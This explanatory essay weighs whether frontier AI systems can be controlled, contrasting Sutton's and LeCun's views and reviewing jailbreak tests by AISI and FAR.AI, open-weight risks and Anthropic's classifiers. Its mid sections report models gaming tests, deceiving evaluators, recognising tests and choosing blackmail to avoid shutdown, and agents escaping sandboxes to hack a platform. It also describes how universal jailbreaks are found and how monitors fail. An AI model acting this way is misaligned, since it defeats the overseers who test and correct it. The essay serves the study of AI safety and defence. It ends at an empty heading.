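# What the record of controlling frontier AI systems shows about whether control is feasible

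## The two claims and what each predicts

Controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means keeping its actions within limits that people set, and being able to notice when something goes wrong, stop the system and correct it. AI companies have had to do this in earnest for only a few years, since they began selling systems that hold conversations, write software and use computers on their own. Several of these companies aim to build systems far more capable than any person, and researchers disagree sharply about whether people could still control them.

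Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, holds that digital intelligence will succeed humanity whether or not people try to restrain it, and that many attempts to restrain it do harm. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 award for work on the neural networks behind current AI, expects machines to match people in every field and people to stay in charge of them. Both men argue mostly from principle. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers have gathered evidence about how today's systems behave under restraint. How far that evidence bears on the dispute depends on what each position implies.

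### Control, alignment and safeguards

Alignment, unlike control, means giving a system aims that match what its developers and users intend, so that it needs less restraint. If a company lets an AI system pay its invoices, a cap on each payment and a clerk who can cancel transfers are forms of control. If the system leaves a suspicious invoice unpaid because training gave it the aim of protecting the company from fraud, it is aligned, at least on that point. A company can have either without the other, and people who are optimistic about AI differ over which one they rely on.

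The most important evidence is about frontier models and agents. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Agents are models that take many steps by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, an agent can open a railway's website and buy a ticket, rather than only suggest a train.

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use or behaviour, and developers usually combine several. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as for help with forging a prescription. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. Monitoring means watching what a system does while it works. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or, more often, another model checks a model's written reasoning for bad intentions or actions. Developers can also restrict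 access, so that only vetted customers get the riskiest abilities. And they can put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting the outside world. For example, a coding agent might get a copy of a company's files on a machine with no internet connection. Most of these safeguards no longer hold for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and change its parameters, and the developer cannot recall it after release.

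A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, someone might get a forged prescription from a model by saying it is a prop for a school play. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a category. Developers and governments look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means paying or assigning people to attack a system's safeguards. A control evaluation tests whether oversight would catch or stop a model that worked against its developer, much as a bank might have a trusted employee play the embezzler to see if the auditors notice.

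Developers have also published rules for themselves, called safety frameworks, which tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which stronger safeguards become mandatory, much as a building code requires sprinklers in buildings above a certain height.

### Sutton's prediction

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), asked Sutton about succession to AI and got an argument in four steps:

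1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and no consensus exists about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

He said that together these make succession inevitable, either to AI or to people augmented by AI. He allowed that outcomes within that range could be good or bad.

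Sutton's argument has no premise about safeguards and involves control only by implication, at its last step. If the most intelligent things gain power whatever people want, then either the systems get past their limits or the people who run them loosen those limits, because a company that hands its decisions to a better decision-maker outcompetes one that keeps them. The second route would involve no jailbreak or escaped agent, just a long series of delegations that each looked sensible to someone. A spotless record of safeguards would therefore rule out only the first of the two ways in which Sutton's prediction could come true.

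He also gives no date. He has put the chance of something resembling artificial general intelligence, a system of roughly human ability, at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. At a lecture in Singapore in June 2025, he suggested that super-intelligent agents would take several decades, as NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reported. He also called large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, a "momentary fixation". His forecast is therefore compatible with a few years in which chatbots mostly stay within bounds, and almost nothing that happens in a single year could refute it.

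Present evidence bears most directly on the premise about the lack of consensus. If rival developers kept expensive safety promises while a competitor pulled ahead, that would count at least slightly against the premise. Sutton's argument does not rely on other writers' attempts to prove formally that nobody could control a superintelligence.

### Sutton's value judgement

Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion but disputed how to feel about it. Sutton regards the arrival of designed intelligence as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, because designers can understand and alter what they design, whereas plants, animals and people replicate without understanding how they work. He seemed to see it as a choice whether to treat the new entities as offspring to be proud of or to recoil from them. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that kinship would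 be a poor reason to give a generation of them power. He added that somebody who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was coming.

Patel proposed treating AI somewhat as parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to hand down, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. But he added that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. His condition requires some control, because a change is voluntary only if people have enough control to refuse it.

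His case against control is political. In his Edmonton keynote, BetaKit reported, he counted letters asking for a pause, efforts to align AI to people's goals and limits on computing power among the calls for "centralized control". He compared them to controls on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions, and said that fear drives the arguments for controlling both machines and people. In Singapore he warned that central authorities would take too much power, abuse it and choke the cooperation that he thinks produces everything good in the world. He would rather change the world that AI systems operate in so that cooperating becomes rational for them, as NUS News put it. He admits that humans are often bad at cooperating.

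Events can count for or against the prediction that control will fail. But no run of successes can refute the claim that control is undesirable, because that is a judgement about what is worth having. Success might even strengthen it, since Sutton has more reason to fear an authority that is better at holding AI in check. Some parts of his case are factual, such as the claim that central control leads to abuse, but testing those would require looking at the history of censorship and trade policy, not at how many hours it takes to jailbreak a chatbot.

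The word "control" also shifts in meaning. Sutton mostly uses it to mean power over who may build AI and on what terms. But a hospital that keeps its own scheduling agent out of patient records is also exercising control, and it needs no central authority to do so. Someone could share all of Sutton's worries about authoritarianism and still want the hospital to do that. His objection applies where control would require states to police every developer at once.

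### Control by design

LeCun's reasons for confidence begin with an attack on the systems that exist. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, called LLMs "not controllable" and backed it with a short piece of arithmetic. An LLM produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

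P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign would fix this.

The formula holds only if errors occur independently, at a constant rate, and no later token can correct an earlier one. These assumptions are a poor description of models that write out their reasoning. Patel mentioned to Sutton that a model working on a maths problem will drop an approach halfway and start again. LeCun has partly conceded this. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are no longer pure LLMs.

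LeCun's alternative is a system that plans. It estimates the current state of the world, then simulates sequences of actions using a world model, a component that predicts what state follows from a given action. A task objective measures how far each sequence's final state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which the system cannot change, add a penalty for unsafe states along the way. The system carries out the sequence with the lowest total. A hospital delivery robot would reject the shortest route if its world model predicted a collision with a patient on it. LeCun calls such systems safe by design, in contrast to LLMs, whose developers rely on fine-tuning (further training on examples of good behaviour). He drew the same contrast in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed.

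This is a difference in kind, but the design shifts the difficulty to predicting harms and specifying the penalty. The guardrails apply to predicted states, so a harm that the world model fails to predict carries no penalty. Someone also has to write the penalty so that it covers what matters and is large enough that no gain on the task outweighs it, and making the penalty immutable doesn't help with either.

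There is also not much to test yet. By April 2026, LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The evidence on frontier systems therefore comes from the kind of model he rejects, and whether it applies to other designs is a separate question.

His statements about that kind of model have not been entirely consistent. At Brown he said that agents which cannot predict the consequences of their actions "might be dangerous". In May 2026 he appeared on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in the episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). The episode description in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* lists why he believes LLMs are intrinsically unsafe as one of the topics. In October he told an audience in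 Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs, too, so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. 박 (2026) reported both remarks in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

The two positions are compatible if "unsafe" means that nobody can guarantee safety. LeCun told Manyika that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but that there will always be a long tail of other questions on which it may produce nonsense. He was talking about wrong answers, but the same reasoning applied to refusals implies that fine-tuning prevents most dangerous answers and that there will always be some unusual prompts, or jailbreaks, that elicit them.

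LeCun thinks a third kind of protection, ordinary engineering, could have prevented recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and said they gave him "zero concerns". He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, inside leaky and badly designed sandboxes. This explanation doesn't depend on his new architecture, and it implies that competent developers could contain today's agents with today's tools.

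He offers less on the longer run. He told Manyika that even when AI systems do science better than people, "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools for their own ends. But what the tools are for doesn't show who ends up with the power, which is the subject of Sutton's fourth step.

### Present methods keeping pace

Other optimists expect the methods that developers already use, or ordinary extensions of them, to keep up as systems improve, so they see no need to wait for a new architecture. They support this view with two arguments, one based on alignment and the other on control.

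Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made the first claim in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. A year earlier he had been nervous, because models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning were cheating on software tests and deceiving people in evaluations, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic then measured its newer models with automated audits. In these audits, one model is given a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model could avert by harming people, and tries to get the target to misbehave. Another model judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better in these audits than the company's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. Leike attributed the improvement to simple interventions. A modest set of extra training data and prompts reduced the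 measured rate of misbehaviour by agents to essentially zero, and it stayed there.

Leike calls the metric very imperfect. A model may behave well because it recognises a test. His team found a dataset that had taught Opus 4.5 to recognise tests and removed it, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. That is decent evidence about one developer's models, and Leike claims no more than that. He published the post half a year before the Hugging Face hack, so he could not have taken that kind of failure into account.

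Leike writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. When they no longer can, much of the present toolkit will not work in the same way, and he calls that problem unsolved. He plans to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust, then let it take the next step, instead of tackling the problem directly. A reader objected under the post that closely related models would share the same subtle errors of judgement, with no independent group to catch them. Leike also notes that the same ease of steering would make it pretty easy to create an evil version of Claude.

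Colleagues who sound gloomier do not disagree with him much about the present. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff on which Leike commented, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". Some of the optimism is also conditional. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that political will and heavy investment could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, because the risk depends so much on how hard people try. He is not forecasting that people will make that effort.

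The other route does not rely on alignment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, a tool that people can and should keep under control. Most of the controls they describe are familiar from other engineering. These include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, and circuit breakers that halt a system when tripped, as stock exchanges halt trading. They also include least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires, and, for some components, formal verification, which can prove mathematically that code meets its specification. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that control without alignment is possible, does not seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthroughs.

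Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in the organisations that deploy it and the permissions and laws they work under, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore reject Sutton's fourth step. They also reject his third, because they consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both points in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. If superintelligence is possible, external limits still depend on people, and a far smarter system might persuade them or find a way around them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on their prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They say that if their view is wrong,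 it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

### Five observations

Almost no single event can refute Sutton's position or LeCun's. A success for control comes too early to refute a prediction about what happens "over time", and a failure can always turn out to involve a flaw in the sandbox. Testing either position requires working out what it implies about a trend, or about what happens after someone fixes the flaw. None of these writers has published forecasts in that form, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments. The last column shows what both sides expect, which therefore does little to decide between them.

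| Observation | Control is futile | Safe by design | Present methods keep pace | Both sides expect it; settles little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort needed to break safeguards | Stops rising, or falls, as models improve | Unusual prompts keep getting past fine-tuned refusals | Rises with each generation of safeguards | Somebody finds a jailbreak |
| Harm in public use | Grows with capability, on no fixed date | Errors and accidents, no catastrophe | Harm that institutions can contain | Some harm, no catastrophe so far |
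| Agents leaving their limits | Continues in well-built sandboxes | Ends once engineers build sandboxes properly | Becomes rarer after each fix | Agents get out of badly built sandboxes |
| Success of oversight tests | Falls as models overtake their overseers | Patchy for LLMs; watching is no substitute for design | Holds while people can follow the models' work | Overseers catch weaker models |
| Promises kept | Developers drop costly promises under competition | No clear prediction | Developers keep most; outsiders enforce the rest | Developers keep cheap promises |

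Harm in public use is the weakest test of the five. Sutton's timetable spans decades, LeCun thinks current AI is not smart enough to dominate anyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects to arrive slowly, so all of them would have predicted a few years without a catastrophe. Cases where agents get past their limits could be more informative, if investigators publish enough about the sandbox to show whether a competent engineer would have built it differently. LeCun would have trouble explaining an escape from a well-built sandbox.

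Unlike the other observations, kept and broken promises are evidence about whether developers will use safeguards, rather than whether the safeguards work. If a developer abandoned a safeguard because a rival was catching up, that would support Sutton's premise that nobody can act for humanity as a whole, but it would not be evidence that the safeguard failed. LeCun's "totally preventable" and Leike's "solvable" are both claims about what developers could do, so a broken promise would not make either of them false.

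## Measuring how hard safeguards are to break

Both sides of the dispute expect somebody to find a jailbreak, so finding one settles very little. Experts who try to jailbreak a system have nearly always succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests developers' safeguards by having its experts pose as attackers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. Because the result is nearly always the same, it cannot show whether control is getting easier or harder.

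Laboratories that test safes have a similar problem, since a good enough team with good enough tools can open any safe. They rate a safe by how many minutes it resists skilled people using a stated set of tools. A comparable rating for an AI system has to state the time or money the attack took, the attacker's skill, and how much of the defences the attacker could see.

Measuring how hard safeguards are to break also requires defining a successful break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies focused on universal jailbreaks rather than one-off lapses. Someone trying to make a nerve agent has dozens of questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them isn't much help.

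### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI timed its experts as they looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the first model. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times the effort, and required developing a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

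A novice may not have to develop a universal jailbreak, though. Once an expert publishes one, anyone can copy it until the developer fixes the weakness. The 10-minute result was an example, because somebody else had already done the hard part. So the second model was harder to break partly because its developer had left no known weakness open, and a developer has to keep fixing weaknesses as they are discovered for as long as the model is on sale.

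AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of defence, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to developers finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. But the 40-fold rise comes from comparing two models in one of the most heavily defended categories, so it shows what developers can achieve when they try rather than an average for the industry. AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other kinds of misuse, and some very recent systems gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

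AISI also looked at whether more capable models resist attack better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. A straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success rates (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31 in size).

The more capable models were neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to break. This is evidence against both the simple claim that greater intelligence by itself makes models harder to restrain and the simple claim that it makes them safer because they understand their rules better. AISI's explanation is that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing defences. That supports the optimists who think present methods can keep pace, but only as long as the effort continues.

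A weak correlation can also hide two effects that cancel out. If capability makes a model easier to attack, but developers defend their most capable models most heavily, the plot would look flat even though each new generation needed more defence than the last. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, according to AISI, a capable model and its user might communicate in a way that a weaker monitoring model cannot follow. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to test models of different ability with the same defences, and the competition data don't include such a test. All the models in the comparison are also far less capable than those Sutton has in mind.

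### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026, AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including those that had the model work as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked because the version OpenAI deployed had a configuration problem.

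AISI's published times aren't comparable enough to show a trend, so the drop from seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards got weaker. The earlier figure was for biology, where defences are usually strongest, and six hours in a less protected category could even be an improvement.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's abilities and risks, describes the company's most intensive safeguard testing to that point. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work.

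OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking systems around the model switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With those systems on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. The drop from 83% to 10% came from the blocking systems, not from the model's own refusals, so LeCun's expectation that unusual prompts will keep getting past fine-tuning held up here.

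AISI's experts did better than the automated search. They tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds while OpenAI fixed what they reported, and in every round they found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, with no apparent loss of ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

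OpenAI gave AISI's experts help that a criminal would not get. They could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before release, but it means that "within hours" is the time a skilled attacker needs when the defender explains why each attempt failed.

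The system card doesn't say how long each round took, which would be the most useful number. If each round took longer than the last, OpenAI's fixes were blocking whole families of attacks, but if every round took the same few hours, they were removing only single jailbreaks that AISI could easily replace. AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests the second, though not conclusively.

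OpenAI reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that internal and external testing found Astra significantly more robust, including over longer stretches of work. These results are encouraging because refusals were the layer that did worst in the CyberGym test. But a refusal rate on a developer's own test set is not comparable with the hours an expert needs to break the safeguards, because the expert can look for attacks the test set left out.

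### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted to know how cheaply someone could break a model using techniques already in circulation. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. The unit they count is the variant, which is one fully specified combination. The software drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

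They ran all 1,500 variants against four leading models in the summer of 2026. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Trying every variant on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each variant on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's 8, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests (54) in at least one domain.

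| Model (developer) | Plain requests answered, out of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-built variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

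The first column of numbers shows how the models responded without any jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if at least one attempt succeeded. By that measure, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe, and Grok not much worse. Under attack, nearly half of the hand-built variants were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, while none were for Sol. Testing the models with a few plainly harmful questions would therefore tell a buyer almost nothing about how well their safeguards resist attack.

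The $58 and $278 figures are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that FAR.AI spent only about $3,700 searching for weaknesses in Grok. A more careful estimate, which allows for near-duplicates and the extra tests an attacker would need to be sure a jailbreak was reliable, is $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the domains where the search succeeded. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a terrorist would have to spend.

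The exception was biology, for which the random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models. The hand-built variants had produced ten against the older Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5. FAR.AI glossed over this when it wrote in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain.

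The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is also better evidence for AISI's explanation than AISI's own correlation is. Robustness improved greatly in biology, but in the other four domains the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. A general effect of capability, in either direction, would be unlikely to produce that pattern, whereas a developer that concentrated on biology would easily produce it.

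### What a score of zero means

Suppose that a proportion p of all the possible variants would be universal jailbreaks for some model. If a tester draws n variants at random, the probability that none of them works is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If none of 1,500 attacks succeeds, the bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2% per attack.

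That calculation wrongly treats all 1,500 variants as random draws. The red-teamer chose 500 of them because their ingredients tend to work, so those 500 don't represent the whole pool. Their failure is still informative, since attacks of the same quality broke Grok 77% of the time. But the sounder bound uses only the 1,000 random variants and comes to 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The rate for Grok was 6.3%, about 20 times that bound.

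A bound of 0.3% also leaves room for a very large number of working jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI's techniques combine into more than 100 million variants, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The test does show that someone picking variants at random would have to try more than 300, on average, to find one that works.

FAR.AI's automatic grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a sample of responses that people checked by hand. If it missed them evenly, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score that counts as "universal". Grok and Gemini are therefore probably even weaker than the table suggests. Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros, because the hand check of 100 responses from GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, found no confirmed jailbreaks.

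The $14,200 figure is the same kind of bound in money. If a universal jailbreak exists, FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding it this way would cost at least that much. The figure is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, including biology in Grok, because it reflects how much searching FAR.AI did. Either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could be ten times as hard to break as the other, and the leaderboard would show the same number for both.

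### Why the two testers disagree

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol within days of its launch and found no universal jailbreaks, although AISI had found them in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. Their results also differed for GPT-5.5, which AISI broke in six hours and FAR.AI failed to break. These results are compatible because the two groups measured resistance to different attackers.

The most important difference is probably that AISI's experts could learn from their failures. FAR.AI fixed all of its attacks in advance and excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to what the target does, mainly because of the cost. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In February 2026, AISI introduced one of the methods FAR.AI had left out, an automated technique that generates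 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 0.3% bound applies only to fixed combinations of known techniques, and however many of those fail, the failures cannot put a bound on other kinds of attack.

AISI could also see inside the safeguards, which made its task even easier. Before FAR.AI started testing, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, which may have made FAR.AI's task harder. AISI's successes were also all in cyber misuse, where OpenAI's monitoring is weaker. On OpenAI's set of difficult cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Weaker cyber monitoring can't fully explain the different results, though, because FAR.AI tested cyber requests too.

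A real attacker is likely to fall somewhere between those in the two tests. Someone who combines known techniques without much thought will probably fail against the best-defended models, while a skilled team that can watch the defences at work will succeed within hours. For public safety, the most important figure is how long a competent criminal group or foreign intelligence service would need without being able to watch the defences, and neither test measures it.

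Still, the first of these results would have been surprising not long ago. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on this kind of problem for a decade and was until recently fairly pessimistic about effective defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. In AISI's earlier comparison, a publicly known weakness was enough to break a leading model in 10 minutes. Two leading models now withstand 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques. This supports the optimists' prediction that each generation of safeguards takes more effort to break, at least for attackers of modest skill and developers who invest in safeguards. For the most skilled attackers, the recorded time needed to break safeguards rose from minutes to hours and has not clearly risen since.

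### What a successful attack is worth

Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on what an attacker gains by breaking it, as well as on the effort required. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, so a jailbreak for cyber misuse gained an attacker little. GPT-5.5 completed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks. In 2 out of 10 attempts, it also carried out all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder notes, however, that nobody was defending the network. If the effort needed for a jailbreak stays at six hours while models keep improving, safeguards become less adequate because the same effort gains the attacker more.

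People once had some hope that jailbreaks would make the extracted answers worse, a loss of quality that researchers called the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite newer work that found this loss disappears as models become more capable, and OpenAI's CyberGym figures are consistent with that finding. FAR.AI checked only whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct, so some of its universal jailbreaks may have produced instructions that would fail in a laboratory.

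Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, made a related objection, saying that the leaderboard was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair point, as a count gives the same weight to a variant that reveals well-known facts about industrial chemicals as to one that gets the model to hack persistently. But the objection is a weaker defence of Gemini in the comparison with Sol and Fable, since those models faced the same requests and had no universal jailbreaks of any severity.

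The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large AI developers, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. The disagreement between AISI and FAR.AI shows why a common scale would be useful and which properties it would have to measure separately. A jailbreak can work on most requests in a domain but produce poor answers. It can take little effort to use but a lot of effort to find. It can also depend on information that only an invited tester has. A single grade that combined these properties would be easy to publish, but it would have a milder form of the same problem as the yes-or-no question.

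### Why nobody can patch an open-weight model

The models discussed so far run on their developers' own computers, so a developer that learns of a jailbreak can change the safeguards for every user at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Resistance to attack therefore depends partly on how reporting is organised. A model that experts can break in seven hours may be tolerable if its developer hears about the break the next day, but much less so if the finder keeps quiet for fear of legal trouble or a banned account.

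None of this works for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot reach copies people already have. Users can leave out any classifier or monitor that came with the model, and they can remove the trained refusals cheaply with basic techniques, as AISI notes. Measuring how many hours a jailbreak takes makes little sense for these models, because users can modify the model instead of tricking it.

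Jailbreaking has become ordinary enough that FAR.AI used it to build its own test. Timm and colleagues needed hundreds of realistic harmful requests, and they had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, write most of them. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the one safeguard that could remain in place when a model's weights are copied, because the model never learns the material and there is nothing for a user to unlock. In October 2026, AISI published an assessment of this method in open-weight models of proteins. The filtering was effective and selective, but it might not survive fine-tuning on the missing material. It is also hard to see how filtering would work for hacking, since repairing software and breaking into it require largely the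 same skills.

Safeguards on closed models can delay attackers. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can easily use it. During that time, companies can repair their software and governments can prepare. The buffer seems to be shrinking for cyber abilities. In 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the gap through most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months.

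This gives some support to Sutton's premise that nobody can act for humanity as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI can make their models hard to break, but they can't stop another developer from publishing the weights of a similar model half a year later. The optimists who trust institutions answer that half a year is enough to fix a great deal of software if people know what to fix. That answer holds only if defenders make those fixes before the similar model's weights are published, and no jailbreak test measures how fast defenders are working.

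## Judging safeguards in public products

Jailbreak tests use hired attackers, but a public product may go a year without a serious attack, and its developer may never learn whether the safeguards stopped anyone or nobody seriously tried. Before crediting a safeguard with preventing some harm, it is worth checking that the model could have helped to cause it, that somebody tried to get that help, and that the safeguard stopped them.

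A rough formula shows how easily a quiet year can mislead:

expected harms = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success from the model's help

Suppose 100 people a year ask a chatbot to help them poison someone, and its help would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. With no safeguards, the chance of a year without an extra poisoning is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If safeguards stop 90 of the 100 people, the chance is about 90%, and if they stop 99, it is 99%. One year without an extra poisoning is therefore very weak evidence of how well the company's safeguards work. For rare and serious harms, most of the evidence has to come from examining separately how many people ask for help, how many of them the safeguards stop, and how much the help would raise their chance of success.

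### How Anthropic builds a classifier

Classifiers reduce the share of attempts that get through. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explained how Anthropic makes them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals.
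2. A model without refusal training writes a large number of requests and answers that cover both lists.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, adding harmless material so that they learn what ordinary use looks like.
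5. In the finished product, the second classifier scores an answer after every token, estimating whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

When a new threat appears, the company can rewrite the constitution and train new classifiers without changing the main model. Lowering the classifiers' threshold for blocking stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework.

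### Thousands of hours of attacks

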